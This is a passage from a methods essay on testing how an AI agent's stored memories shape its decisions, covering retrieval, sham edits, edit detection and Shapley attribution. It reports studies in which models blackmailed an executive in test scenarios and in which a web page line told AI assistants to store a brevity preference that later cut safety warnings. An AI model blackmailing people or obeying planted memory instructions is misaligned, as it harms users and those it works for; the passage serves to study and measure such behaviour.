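| 3 | "Velo delivers the next day" | 0.74 |
| 4 | "Orlo has 20% off paper in June" | 0.71 |

With the store intact, the search returns the Orlo note and the entries about Tarn and Velo. After the experimenter deletes the Orlo note, the search returns the entries about Tarn, Velo and the discount. Suppose the assistant avoids Orlo in 90% of runs with the original three entries, 60% with only the Tarn and Velo entries, and 25% with the Tarn, Velo and discount entries. Deleting the note and searching again then lowers avoidance by 65 percentage points, of which 30 come from losing the note and 35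 from adding the discount entry.

A replacement can also hide an effect. If the fourth entry were "Ask Orlo for tracking numbers, its parcels run late", the assistant might avoid Orlo as often as before because of an entry it had not seen in the original run. The log would list three entries in both runs, so the experimenter has to check which entries they were.

Replacement matters most when an agent retrieves few records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies three agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks. One writes code to answer questions about health records and retrieves four past tasks at a time. Another classifies network traffic and retrieves three, and the last plans a car's path and retrieves one. If an experimenter deletes that one record and searches again, the driving agent works from a different example.

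In the same study, the researchers deleted records that the agents had retrieved repeatedly with poor results. When they judged those results strictly, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network traffic. The agents retrieved other records in place of the deleted ones, so the gains show that the deleted records were worse than their replacements, but they might still have been better than no record at all.

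### Searching again or freezing the results

Let R be the k entries that the retriever returns from the full store, i the deleted entry and j its replacement. Let u(A) be the expected outcome when the model sees the entries in A. Two different experiments are possible:

fresh retrieval: u(R) − u((R ∖ {i}) ∪ {j})

fixed retrieval: u(R) − u(R ∖ {i})

In the Orlo example, fresh retrieval gives 90 − 25 = 65 points and fixed retrieval gives 90 − 60 = 30.

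Fresh retrieval measures the leave-one-out effect on the whole store, v(M) − v(M ∖ {i}). It shows what will happen if a developer permanently removes the entry, including the effect of the discount. Fixed retrieval shows whether the text contributed to a decision, given the other entries the agent saw at the time. A researcher investigating why the assistant avoided Orlo on the second of June needs fixed retrieval, because the discount was not in the assistant's input that day.

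*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed retrieval to find entries that make an agent's answers worse. It searches once, freezes the results, and runs every test on subsets of them. *MeClear* calls the effect of removing one entry from these results a leave-one-out effect, a term that can also mean the effect of removing an entry from the store. The system hides a harmful entry only for the current request and leaves the store unchanged, since the entry may help with another task. Deleting it permanently would also allow later searches to retrieve a replacement that the tests never covered.

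The two effects are equal if the replacement has no influence, or if the system shows every entry above a similarity threshold instead of a fixed number. If the retriever tries to return a varied selection, removing one entry may change which others it picks, so the difference can involve more than one replacement. Agents that search several times during a task are harder to study because a different first result can lead to different queries, and freezing only the first search does not keep the later ones from changing.

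Running both versions takes only one extra set of runs, because they share the intact condition. However, fixed retrieval has its own side effect of reducing the number of entries the model sees from three to two.

### Changes in form

Removing an entry shortens the input, moves the text below it and may renumber the list. Renumbering can matter because some agents refer to entries by number in their reasoning ("Memory Item 3"). If the entry was the only one under its heading, the software may drop the heading too.

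A heading alone can change how a model uses memory. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term conversations, gave one model different kinds of context before each reply. Two of the conditions differed in both their messages and their headings, which were "RELEVANT MEMORIES" and "RECENT CONVERSATION". In a matched test, changing only the heading shifted the model's use of memory by 10 to 14 points. Part of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from the heading, but how much can't be determined from this design.

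Zhao and colleagues designed their interventions to separate content from form. Their full study, which included the general-knowledge tests described earlier, covered four agent frameworks, nine environments and 13 language models (10 in the paper's first version). The environments included exam questions, simulated housework and shopping websites. The researchers altered two kinds of entry: raw trajectories, which record an earlier run step by step, and condensed lessons, which give general advice drawn from such runs.

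| Intervention | Applied to | What the model still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Both | Nothing, not even the heading |
| Empty | Both | The heading |
| Shuffle | Trajectories | The heading and all the steps, in random order |
| Corrupt | Lessons | The heading and damaged advice |
| Irrelevant | Both | The heading and text unrelated to the task |
| Filler | Lessons | The heading and meaningless symbols |

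Models process an emptied entry differently from a removed one, although the only difference is that the emptied entry keeps its heading. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the input influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. When they emptied the lessons, that part's influence rose in the models' early layers, then quickly faded in later ones. The models apparently treated the empty slot as a place where useful text might be.

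### When filler works as well as advice

One of the four frameworks, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. After each task, a model writes these as entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and one to five sentences of advice. The agent sees the three most relevant entries on its next task. According to Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, agents with this memory outperformed agents without it by 8.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

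Zhao and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with the same model on four kinds of WebArena site. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols, made little difference to success and sometimes raised it slightly. A researcher who had only removed the lessons would have attributed the entire loss to their missing content.

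The filler condition splits that loss into two parts:

loss from removal = (success with lessons − success with filler) + (success with filler − success with nothing)

The first bracket estimates how much the content contributes, and the second how much the form does. In ReasoningBank, nearly all of the loss is in the second. Length probably doesn't explain this, at least if the filler resembled the paper's example, which replaces two long sentences of advice with two short lines of symbols. The heading in that example also tells the model to use the experience below it as a reference, which might make the model work more carefully even when there is nothing to refer to. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the gain may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

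The form of a memory matters less in some agents. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, agents lost 14.1 points when their notes were blank and recovered only 2.6 of those points when given notes from another task, so most of the loss came from the missing content.

### Whether agents ignore condensed lessons

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents rely on raw trajectories but often disregard or misinterpret condensed lessons. Redundancy could produce the same pattern, because ExpeL supplies both, and damaging one changes little if they contain the same information. The *ExpeL* project page lists success rates on simulated household tasks of 50% with lessons alone, 55% with trajectories alone and 59% with both. Removing the lessons from the full system would lower success by only four percentage points, even if they were useful to an agent that had no trajectories.

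ReasoningBank rules out this explanation, because its agents see no trajectories from earlier tasks and the filler replaces all the lessons at once. It does not rule out knowledge already in the model's weights, which is how the researchers explain the flat results on general-knowledge questions. For example, one lesson is to use a website's search function with precise keywords, which a capable model may do unprompted. But if the weights already supplied everything useful, removing the lessons should not have lowered success either, so that drop would still have to be due to the heading or chance.

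On a single site, a difference between conditions could be due to chance. The WebArena tests had 187 tasks on the shopping site and 106 on the forum site. If about half the tasks succeed and the conditions do not truly differ, 95% of comparisons would show a difference of no more than about 10 percentage points on the shopping site and 13 on the forum site. The 8.3% gain that Google Research reported, if it means percentage points, would be hard to detect with so few tasks. Pooling all 584 tasks from the four sites would reduce the margin to about six points, and comparing the conditions task by task could reduce it further.

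Small samples also make it hard to tell which entries agents use and which they ignore. In a test of G-Memory, a framework in which several agents share a store, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 household tasks. With filler instead of lessons, it completed 77.6%, or one task fewer. Emptying the trajectories recorded by the agents themselves lowered success by 6.8 points, or nine tasks, which Zhao and colleagues count as evidence that agents depend on them. With so few tasks, the margin of error for a difference is about ten points, so neither result is clearly different from zero or from the other. Only the largest effect is clearly different from zero. Success fell to 47.8%, a loss of 41 tasks, when the researchers replaced human-selected trajectories with irrelevant ones.

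The interventions also differ in strength. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, visible error markers replace only a few words, and a reader can still follow the advice to check a person's exact name. If performance changes little after such an edit, the useful part may have survived. In the example of an irrelevant trajectory, an agent asked to find the birthplace of someone's father looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". Replacing a good trajectory with this one removes useful information and adds a bad example, and an agent that copies it will do worse than one with no example. The large loss in G-Memory may therefore overstate how much the agents gained from the original trajectories.

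Memories can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, in which case the change in average success understates their influence. Zhao and colleagues classified the WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. The percentages they publish for Gemini 2.5 Flash are possible only if there were at least 31 such tasks on the shopping site and at least 84 across all four sites. Success was higher with the lessons on every site, so even more tasks must have changed from failure to success. The outcome therefore changed on more than a quarter of the tasks, far more than the change in the average suggests. Some of these reversals are due to chance, and running the intact agent twice would show how many.

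The transcripts show that at least some lessons affected the agent's behavior, whether or not they improved its answers. In one task, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including the shipping fee. The agent with lessons found an order from October 2022 and considered opening it, but decided not to, citing a lesson against doing so if the total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32. The agent without lessons opened a different order and reported $365.42.

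The example also raises doubt about the scoring. The language model that judged which runs had succeeded accepted the second answer, but the user had asked about 2022, and another transcript in the same appendix dates that order to May 2023. Such mistakes add noise, which makes a real difference between conditions harder to see.

Zhao and colleagues also support their reading with estimates of how much each part of the input influenced the output. Lessons scored low throughout the network, while the record of the current run dominated the later layers. However, they measured this only in ExpeL, where trajectories were also present, and only on the input just before the agent's final action. A lesson that shaped the agent's plan at the start would by then act mostly through the steps the agent had already taken, so the measure would count its influence as part of the current run's.

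The ReasoningBank results are therefore fairly good evidence that the advice added little to average success, but much weaker evidence that agents ignore it.

### Evidence that agents follow retrieved records

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles the task in a record the agent retrieves, the agent's output often closely resembles the output in that record. They call this experience-following.

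The correlation alone doesn't prove that the record influenced the output. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so an agent with no memory might also produce similar outputs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* provides better evidence in a second experiment with the driving agent. For each task, the researchers kept the same retrieved record but replaced the model's past planned path with the correct one. This changed the agent's performance immediately. The gap between this agent and the original then widened as the original kept saving flawed paths, whether it saved every run or used a lenient filter.

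This design avoids the problems of an ordinary deletion because the retriever selected the same records in both conditions and the agent saw the same number of them. The change in performance must therefore come from the paths. The researchers also added noise to a fixed set of records, and performance dropped within 500 tasks.

With a strict filter, the original agent caught up with the version that had correct paths and did slightly better after about 2,000 tasks. A record can be more useful than the correct answer, so correcting an entry does not always show the most it could contribute.

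These records are raw trajectories, so the finding supports only half of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, that agents use raw trajectories. It doesn't establish how agents use condensed advice. Agents also don't follow every record they retrieve. Many of the records whose deletion raised accuracy on health questions described tasks similar to the new ones, but the agent's output did not resemble the outputs in those records. An experimenter who chooses records to delete by their similarity to the task may pick some that the agent would not have followed.

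### Sham edits

A sham edit repeats the operation of the experiment without touching the information under test. Medical researchers use sham surgery in the same way, to separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of being operated on. For the Orlo note, the sham has to match the edit that the experimenter makes:

| Edit to the Orlo note | Matching sham edit | What the sham controls for |
|---|---|---|
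| Delete it and search again | Delete an unrelated entry of similar rank and search again | A new entry moving up |
| Hide it from the frozen results | Hide an unrelated entry from the frozen results | Shorter input, renumbering |
| Replace it with neutral text | Replace an unrelated entry with neutral text | Unfamiliar text in the input |
| Change the fact it records | Reword it and keep the fact | Changes in wording |

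The experimenter subtracts the sham effect from the measured effect. Since both start from the same intact agent, its score cancels out:

(intact − edited) − (intact − sham) = sham − edited

The note's effect should therefore be measured by comparing the two edited agents. Suppose the assistant avoids Orlo in 60% of runs when the note is missing from the frozen results and in 84% when the Velo entry is missing. The corrected effect of the note is then 24 points, compared with 30 without the correction.

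Hiding the Velo entry is an imperfect control, because the assistant may order from Orlo more often when a good alternative is missing from its memory. Subtracting that effect would understate the note's importance. All three retrieved entries are about suppliers, so there may be no unrelated one to hide. The experimenter could instead replace the note with a harmless fact about the same supplier, such as "Orlo sends its invoices as PDF files". This removes only the complaint and keeps the number of entries, the approximate length and the mention of Orlo. A reworded version of the note then serves as the sham.

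In tests with fresh retrieval, the experimenter also has to check where the reworded note ranks. Rewording changes the note's vector, and if the note drops from second to fourth place, the assistant no longer sees it, so the sham edit acts as a deletion.

No single sham edit is certain to be neutral, so it helps to make several. If hiding each of 19 unrelated entries in turn changes avoidance by no more than five points, a change of 30 points after hiding the note is hard to attribute to the act of hiding an entry. If the note were no different from the others, it would have a one in 20 chance of having the largest effect. This takes many more runs than one deletion, but the experimenter can reuse the sham runs for every entry tested on those tasks.

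The choice of neutral text matters too. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrote its size-limited text memory to keep the important details. The researchers altered 40% of the conversation turns, either by changing details or by using random text. Changing details lowered the agent's final recall by 17 points compared with a clean rewrite, while random text had no effect on average. The two methods altered similar shares of the turns that contained an answer (37% for changed details and 40% for random text), so the random text had not simply missed the answers. Perhaps the model recognized the random text as junk and recovered the answers from what was left, but treated plausible false details as true. An experimenter who had used only random text could have concluded that the details in those turns did not matter.

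## Edits the model overrides or recognises as foreign

Overwriting an entry keeps the number of entries the same and the input about the same length, so it avoids some side effects of deletion. But the experimenter has to write the new text. If they replace "Orlo delivered late in March and April" with "Orlo always delivers on time!", the assistant reads a note that it would probably never have written. It may disregard the note, which gives a false negative, or react to how odd it is, for example by asking a manager, which can give a false positive.

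### How an edited memory can look wrong

The new note may contradict other entries, such as an April summary that still contains "Orlo late twice". It may differ in style if the assistant's other notes are dry and dated. It may state a preference that the model doesn't have. An edit can also leave a reference to a missing entry, such as "Avoid for urgent orders, see delivery note" when the delivery note no longer exists.

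*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) warns that a model freely editing its own memory files can drop a reference to supporting evidence or leave a link to a missing paragraph. The paper's system therefore holds back each edit until software has checked the links, source references and dates. An experimenter could run similar checks on an edited memory store, which would catch a broken link but not a note that contradicts nearby notes.

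An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself in that context, and off-policy if it probably wouldn't have. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action.) If the office manager's complaint is still in the stored conversation, the assistant would be unlikely to conclude that Orlo is punctual, so the replacement is off-policy however well the experimenter imitates the assistant's style.

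The scoring needs a separate category for reactions to the edit itself. In an invented example, the assistant with the original note orders from another supplier in 90% of runs and from Orlo in 10%. With the false note, it orders from another supplier in 50%, orders from Orlo in 20%, and stops to ask a manager in 30%. If the experimenter counts only orders from other suppliers as avoiding Orlo, the edit lowers avoidance by 40 percentage points. If they also count the runs where the assistant asks a manager, the edit lowers it by 10 points. Neither figure measures how much the assistant relied on the late deliveries, so the experimenter should report the questions to the manager separately.

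### Handwritten sentences with little effect

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits in the blackmail test described earlier and in a similar whistleblowing test. They tried to discourage both behaviours by inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. The sentence was a suggested alternative, a thought about the consequences, an expression of doubt, an ethical concern, a call to pause, or a question about the current approach.

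The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from other models' reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, they cut the reasoning at the chosen point, let the model write a batch of possible next sentences, and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers had chosen the five positions in each chain of thought where a change mattered most, but randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern.

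They also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and classified what the model did next:

| Source of the sentence | Test | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another model | Blackmail | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Handwritten | Blackmail | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | Blackmail | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
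| Resampled in context | Blackmail | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Another model | Whistleblowing | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | Whistleblowing | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in context | Whistleblowing | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

The models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. Most off-policy sentences still changed the plan for at least a line or two, so being ignored can't be the main reason they failed. Either the model soon returned to its old plan, or the new plan was no better. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to drop an idea about the executive's passcode and consider reporting his affair instead. A visible reaction to an edited note therefore doesn't prove the edit had its intended effect.

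The model has no separate record of who wrote a sentence and continues only from the text in front of it, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording. An off-policy sentence such as "But I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere, while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", refers to the plan just before it. Even when the researchers had an AI agent choose sentences using the probability that the model assigned to each word, these had less effect than resampled ones. Similarly, if an experimenter writes "Orlo is fine" as a replacement note and nothing changes, the note may have been too generic to matter.

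Mathematics was partly an exception. On problems from the MATH benchmark, the models ignored 9% of handwritten sentences and 32% of resampled ones, although the resampled sentences still changed the subsequent text the most on average. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy. A short factual note, such as a price or a delivery date, may be more like a mathematical correction, in which case writing it by hand would weaken it less.

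### Detecting an edit and resisting it

Developers and researchers often prefill a model's output, which means they write part of it themselves and let the model continue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell such text from their own. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which that model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. The topics were harmless, so a model that rejected the inserted text was not just refusing dangerous content.

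The researchers tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways. They inserted reasoning that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence, or the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. They then measured two things. Detection means that the model, when asked, says that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that it doesn't end up with the option the inserted text argued for. When that text argued against Opus 4.5's usual preference, the results were:

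| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text that it had written itself. Its detection rate depended on how it was prompted. Letting it reason before answering helped, as did explaining how prefilling works, and with the most effective prompting it detected 95% of the tampered reasoning. That figure may not apply to other kinds of text. In 97% of the cases where Opus 4.5 flagged inserted reasoning, its explanation cited an odd structure, mainly a visible tag marking the text as thinking. The model rarely writes this tag when answering casual questions.

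Different features of the text affected detection and resistance most. The researchers had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection (the chance that Opus 4.5 flagged the text divided by the chance that it didn't) by 4.7, but had little effect on resistance. Arguing against Opus 4.5's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7.

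An experimenter therefore can't rule out a false null by asking the agent whether its notes look genuine. The agent may say yes and still go against an edited note because it disagrees with the content. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its ability to detect the tampering fell almost to chance. In its explanations, the model blamed a leading question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. If someone plants a note recording a harmful preference and the agent behaves well anyway, it may be rejecting that preference in particular and might still follow its memory on other matters.

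Models seem to rarely voice suspicion of edits unless someone asks. In a separate test, the team gave 14 models conversations in which another source had replaced one of the assistant's replies. Several models could tell replaced replies from original ones when asked, but they almost never mentioned the replacement when they only had to continue the conversation. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

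Warnings can make an agent more suspicious. When the system prompt included a warning about inserted text, Opus 4.5's resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. In one condition, it also abandoned its own untampered answer in 12% of runs, up from 1%. Many developers warn their agents about malicious text, which might make those agents distrust genuine notes too. The edited and intact agents should therefore receive the same warning.

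### Tags that only the model could see

Some of the cues came from the software that stored the transcripts rather than from the writing. The team used Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute. When Inspect reloaded replies written by GPT-5.2, it could attach a hidden tag to each one, containing a coded message identifier. The tag appeared in the text sent to the model but not in Inspect's transcript viewer, so a researcher reading the conversation there would have missed it. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the replies. After the team removed them, the share of chat transcripts that Opus 4.5 attributed to another author fell from 34% to 10%.

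A memory store could reveal an edit in the same way. Many systems attach dates, identifiers or source links to their entries, and an entry rewritten by hand may have the date of the edit or lack an identifier that all the others have. The experimenter should compare the exact text sent to the model before and after the edit, including anything the memory program doesn't display.

Imitating the agent's style also makes insertions harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues gave the model that wrote the inserted text five examples of Opus 4.5's answers, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for answers, and from 9% to 0% for earlier replies. Resistance fell less, as expected if it depends mostly on content. For a memory edit, the experimenter could show the writer five of the agent's existing notes, which would make a false statement less conspicuous but no easier for the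 agent to accept.

### Reactions that don't appear in the answer

A model may process its own text differently without reporting anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text:

H = − Σ p(w) log p(w)

The entropy H is a sum over every possible next piece w, and it is zero when the model is certain. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same prompts. The gap remained when the researchers presented the replies as messages from the user, or without any chat formatting. They then tested five models on one another's text, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The version of Llama without chat training showed no gap.

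Part of the explanation is surprise. The researchers added one word to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed. With S as the surprise of the added word, −log p(w), the relative change was roughly

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data, and a is positive. The next prediction becomes less certain after a word more surprising than expected, and more certain after an unsurprising one. A strangely worded note could thus make a model less certain of what comes next whatever the note says. But this experiment measured only the very next prediction, and nobody knows whether a change that small could affect the choice of a supplier several sentences later.

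When a model says outright that text is not its own, it seems to use another mechanism, which compares the text with what it had intended to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, forced a model to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But when the researchers added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the forced word, the model often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier state. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but the researchers describe such abilities as highly unreliable.

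Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama. By replacing the model's internal record of the user's question with that of a different question, they could make it report tampering where there had been none. The replacement did not affect the model's internal signals for surprise.

An agent that opens its notes in a new session no longer has the internal state it had when it wrote them. It can compare a note with what it would have written only if the source conversation is also in its input. Otherwise, it can detect an edit only from the note's text or formatting, so memory edits may be harder to detect than edits within a conversation.

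### Evidence from stored notes

In the insertion and tampering experiments, researchers edited a model's reasoning or replies, but an agent usually receives its notes as a file, a tool's output or part of the instructions. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they did not test tool outputs, retrieved documents or file contents. No published study appears to have measured how often agents recognise an edited memory file. There is more evidence on whether agents follow notes they did not write.

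Delay may weaken a model's ability to tell its own words from words supplied by others. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models word pairs in which either the researchers or the model had supplied the second word, then asked who had supplied it. When the task required almost no memory, the models identified their own words nearly perfectly. After a delay, they did slightly better on the words that came from outside.

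Agents also don't seem to ignore notes just because another model wrote them. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, though their own memories helped most. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), a small model gained more from other models' memories than from its own, probably because stronger models wrote better ones. Larger models did about as well with either, or slightly worse with other models' memories. Off-policy notes can therefore have substantial effects, unlike the off-policy sentences in the blackmail test.

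The wording of an edit may matter more than who wrote it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested whether models would grant a request on the strength of a supporting statement. They granted about 80% of requests whether the statement had no source, came from a user or cited a forged authority, except that a Haiku model granted 47% when the statement came from a user. How confident the statement sounded mattered much more than its source. Replacing "Orlo may have been late in April" with "Orlo delivered on time in April" changes both the fact and the certainty. Using "Orlo may have delivered on time in April" instead changes only the fact.

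The closest comparison between handwritten and self-written notes comes from Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*. Five models answered 100 everyday questions in which a fact about the user made some warning essential. For instance, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, and needed to hear about carbon monoxide. In one condition, Cahyono wrote "Prefers short, simple answers" into the model's memory. In another, the model summarised a web page containing a line that told AI assistants to remember this preference, and then wrote its own notes. The table gives the increase in answers that left out an essential point, compared with a matching condition without the preference:

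| Model | Preference written by hand | Notes written by the model | Notes recording a preference for brevity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +47 points | +43 points | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +15 points | +17 points | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +17 points | +6 points | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +7 points | No change | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +10 points | No change | 0% |

Gemini and DeepSeek always saved the preference, and the handwritten line affected them about as much as their own notes did, so writing the note by hand did not weaken it, at least for a short, ordinary preference. Haiku never saved the preference from the web page, but followed it when Cahyono put it in memory. The text had a real effect on Haiku, which would matter if the user had stated the preference. But an experimenter who edited Haiku's memory to test whether web pages can influence it would have reported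 a danger that did not arise in this test.

### Letting the agent write its own notes

When the false note conflicts with the conversation behind it, better imitation of the agent's style is not enough. The best available remedy is the replay mentioned earlier, in which the experimenter changes the conversation and the agent writes new notes from it. For the Orlo complaint, the experimenter would

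1. remove the complaint from the conversation of 30 April, or change it to a remark about a punctual delivery;
2. let the assistant write new replies from that point on;
3. run the usual memory-writing step on the changed conversation and on every later session that could depend on it;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 with the original complaint in place;
5. freeze the resulting stores and give both agents the same order for paper.

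The notes are then on-policy, because the agent wrote them in a context that supports them. Summaries and other derived entries agree with one another, and no entry refers to a missing one.

Step 4 is the sham edit, as with the rebuilt summaries described earlier, since the model writes slightly different notes each time. Let h be the original history, h′ the changed one, and W(h) the store that the agent writes from h. The effect to estimate is

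E[v(W(h))] − E[v(W(h′))]

where each average is over many possible stores. Running the agent more often on a single store can't average out the luck of how that store turned out. With J stores in a condition and n runs on each, the variance of the measured average is

τ² / J + σ² / (J × n)

where τ is the standard deviation between stores and σ is the standard deviation between runs on the same store. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and σ is 40. A hundred runs on one store give a standard error of about 11 points, while ten runs on each of ten stores give about 5. The second plan uses the same number of test runs, but it requires nine more rewritings.

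### What else the new history changes

Cahyono also used this remedy. A user chatted with the assistant about a task such as organising a garage or planning a dinner, and mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model wrote its own notes, then answered one of the 100 questions in a later session. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made it. In four of the five models, later answers missed an essential point 5 to 14 percentage points more often than with a neutral memory.

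But the neutral memory didn't come from an earlier chat. When Cahyono compared the same chat with and without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points. In the other models, some of the apparent effect came from having had an earlier chat. This stricter control used only one answer per question, so it could have missed a small effect. It is still the right comparison because it changes only the remark, and any extra conversation gives the model more to write down. Even three unrelated lines in memory raised Gemini's share of incomplete answers from 16% to 28%.

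The agent also interprets the changed remark when it writes new notes. From a single comment in one conversation, GPT-6 Luna wrote that the user "gets anxious easily" and added advice to use gentle language. The assistant might similarly turn the complaint about Orlo into "The manager dislikes delays, always choose the fastest supplier". Removing the complaint would then remove a general rule as well as a fact about Orlo. The rule is part of the complaint's effect, so an experimenter who wants to measure that whole effect should leave the rule in. An experimenter who wants to know how the assistant uses Orlo's delivery record has to read the new notes and separate the rule from the fact, perhaps by keeping only pairs of memory stores that differ only in that record.

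After an edit, the rest of the conversation may no longer make sense. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced an earlier assistant reply with neutral text and regenerated the later replies, but kept all the user's messages. This holds the user's side constant, but a message may refer to something the edit removed. If the manager later wrote "Thanks for sorting out the Orlo problem", the assistant could infer that there had been a problem. The experimenter can rewrite such a message or use a simulated user, but either choice changes more of the conversation than the complaint alone.

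Events outside the conversation are harder to handle. Suppose the complaint led the assistant to move the May orders to Tarn. The new notes don't mention any problem with Orlo, but the firm's order system still shows the switch, and the assistant may wonder about the reason. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes two effects that an experimenter might want here. Let Y(h, s) be the expected outcome when the agent has history h and the outside world is in state s, and let s′ be the state that would have followed from the changed history. Then

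direct effect = Y(h, s) − Y(h′, s)

total effect = Y(h, s) − Y(h′, s′)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes only what the agent reads and leaves the rest of the world as it is. This is easier than measuring the total effect, but it pairs a history without the complaint with an order system that still reflects it, which would not occur naturally. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to either restart from before the complaint and let events unfold both with and without it, or change the history and the order system together. A simulated office can be restarted from 29 April. A real firm can't repeat its May orders, so its experimenters would have to create the alternative records by hand, which would bring back the problem of off-policy text, this time in the order system.

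Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they give a robot the memory of a different episode. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) keeps the robot's current input fixed, replaces only its stored history, and measures the remaining mismatch where the two meet. For the office assistant, the experimenter could list every record that conflicts with the new notes and check in the logs whether the assistant opened any of them before choosing a supplier.

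## Entries that matter only in combination

Even a clean deletion of one entry can mislead, because an entry's effect depends on what else the agent can read. Deleting entries one at a time can miss the effect of entries that substitute for each other, and it can count the same effect twice when entries work only together, so the experimenter also has to test combinations.

### Three measures

The leave-one-out effect, v(M) − v(M ∖ {i}), measures an entry only against the full store.

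The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also takes smaller stores into account. Imagine building the store from nothing by adding its n entries one at a time in random order, and crediting each entry with the change in outcome when it goes in. An entry's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

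The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and the first factor is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i. In any order the credits add up to v(M) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that satisfies a short list of axioms.

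The interaction between entries a and b is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

I(a, b) = v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

*Retrieval as Traversal* (2026) applies this formula to agent memories and notes that the result equals the change in one entry's value when the other is already present. Two entries make each other more useful if their interaction is positive and less useful if it is negative.

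With only two entries, the interaction is the leave-one-out effect of an entry minus the effect of adding that entry to an empty store, and the entry's Shapley value is the average of those two effects.

### Substitutes and joint need

Suppose the store contains the Orlo note and an April summary that repeats it, and either one is enough for the assistant to avoid Orlo. In another store, the assistant avoids Orlo only if it has both the note and the rule "Drop any supplier that is late twice". With invented numbers, the two stores compare as follows:

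| | Note and summary (either is enough) | Note and rule (both needed) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoids Orlo with neither entry | 0.1 | 0 |
| With the note only | 0.9 | 0 |
| With the other entry only | 0.9 | 0 |
| With both | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total effect of the pair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
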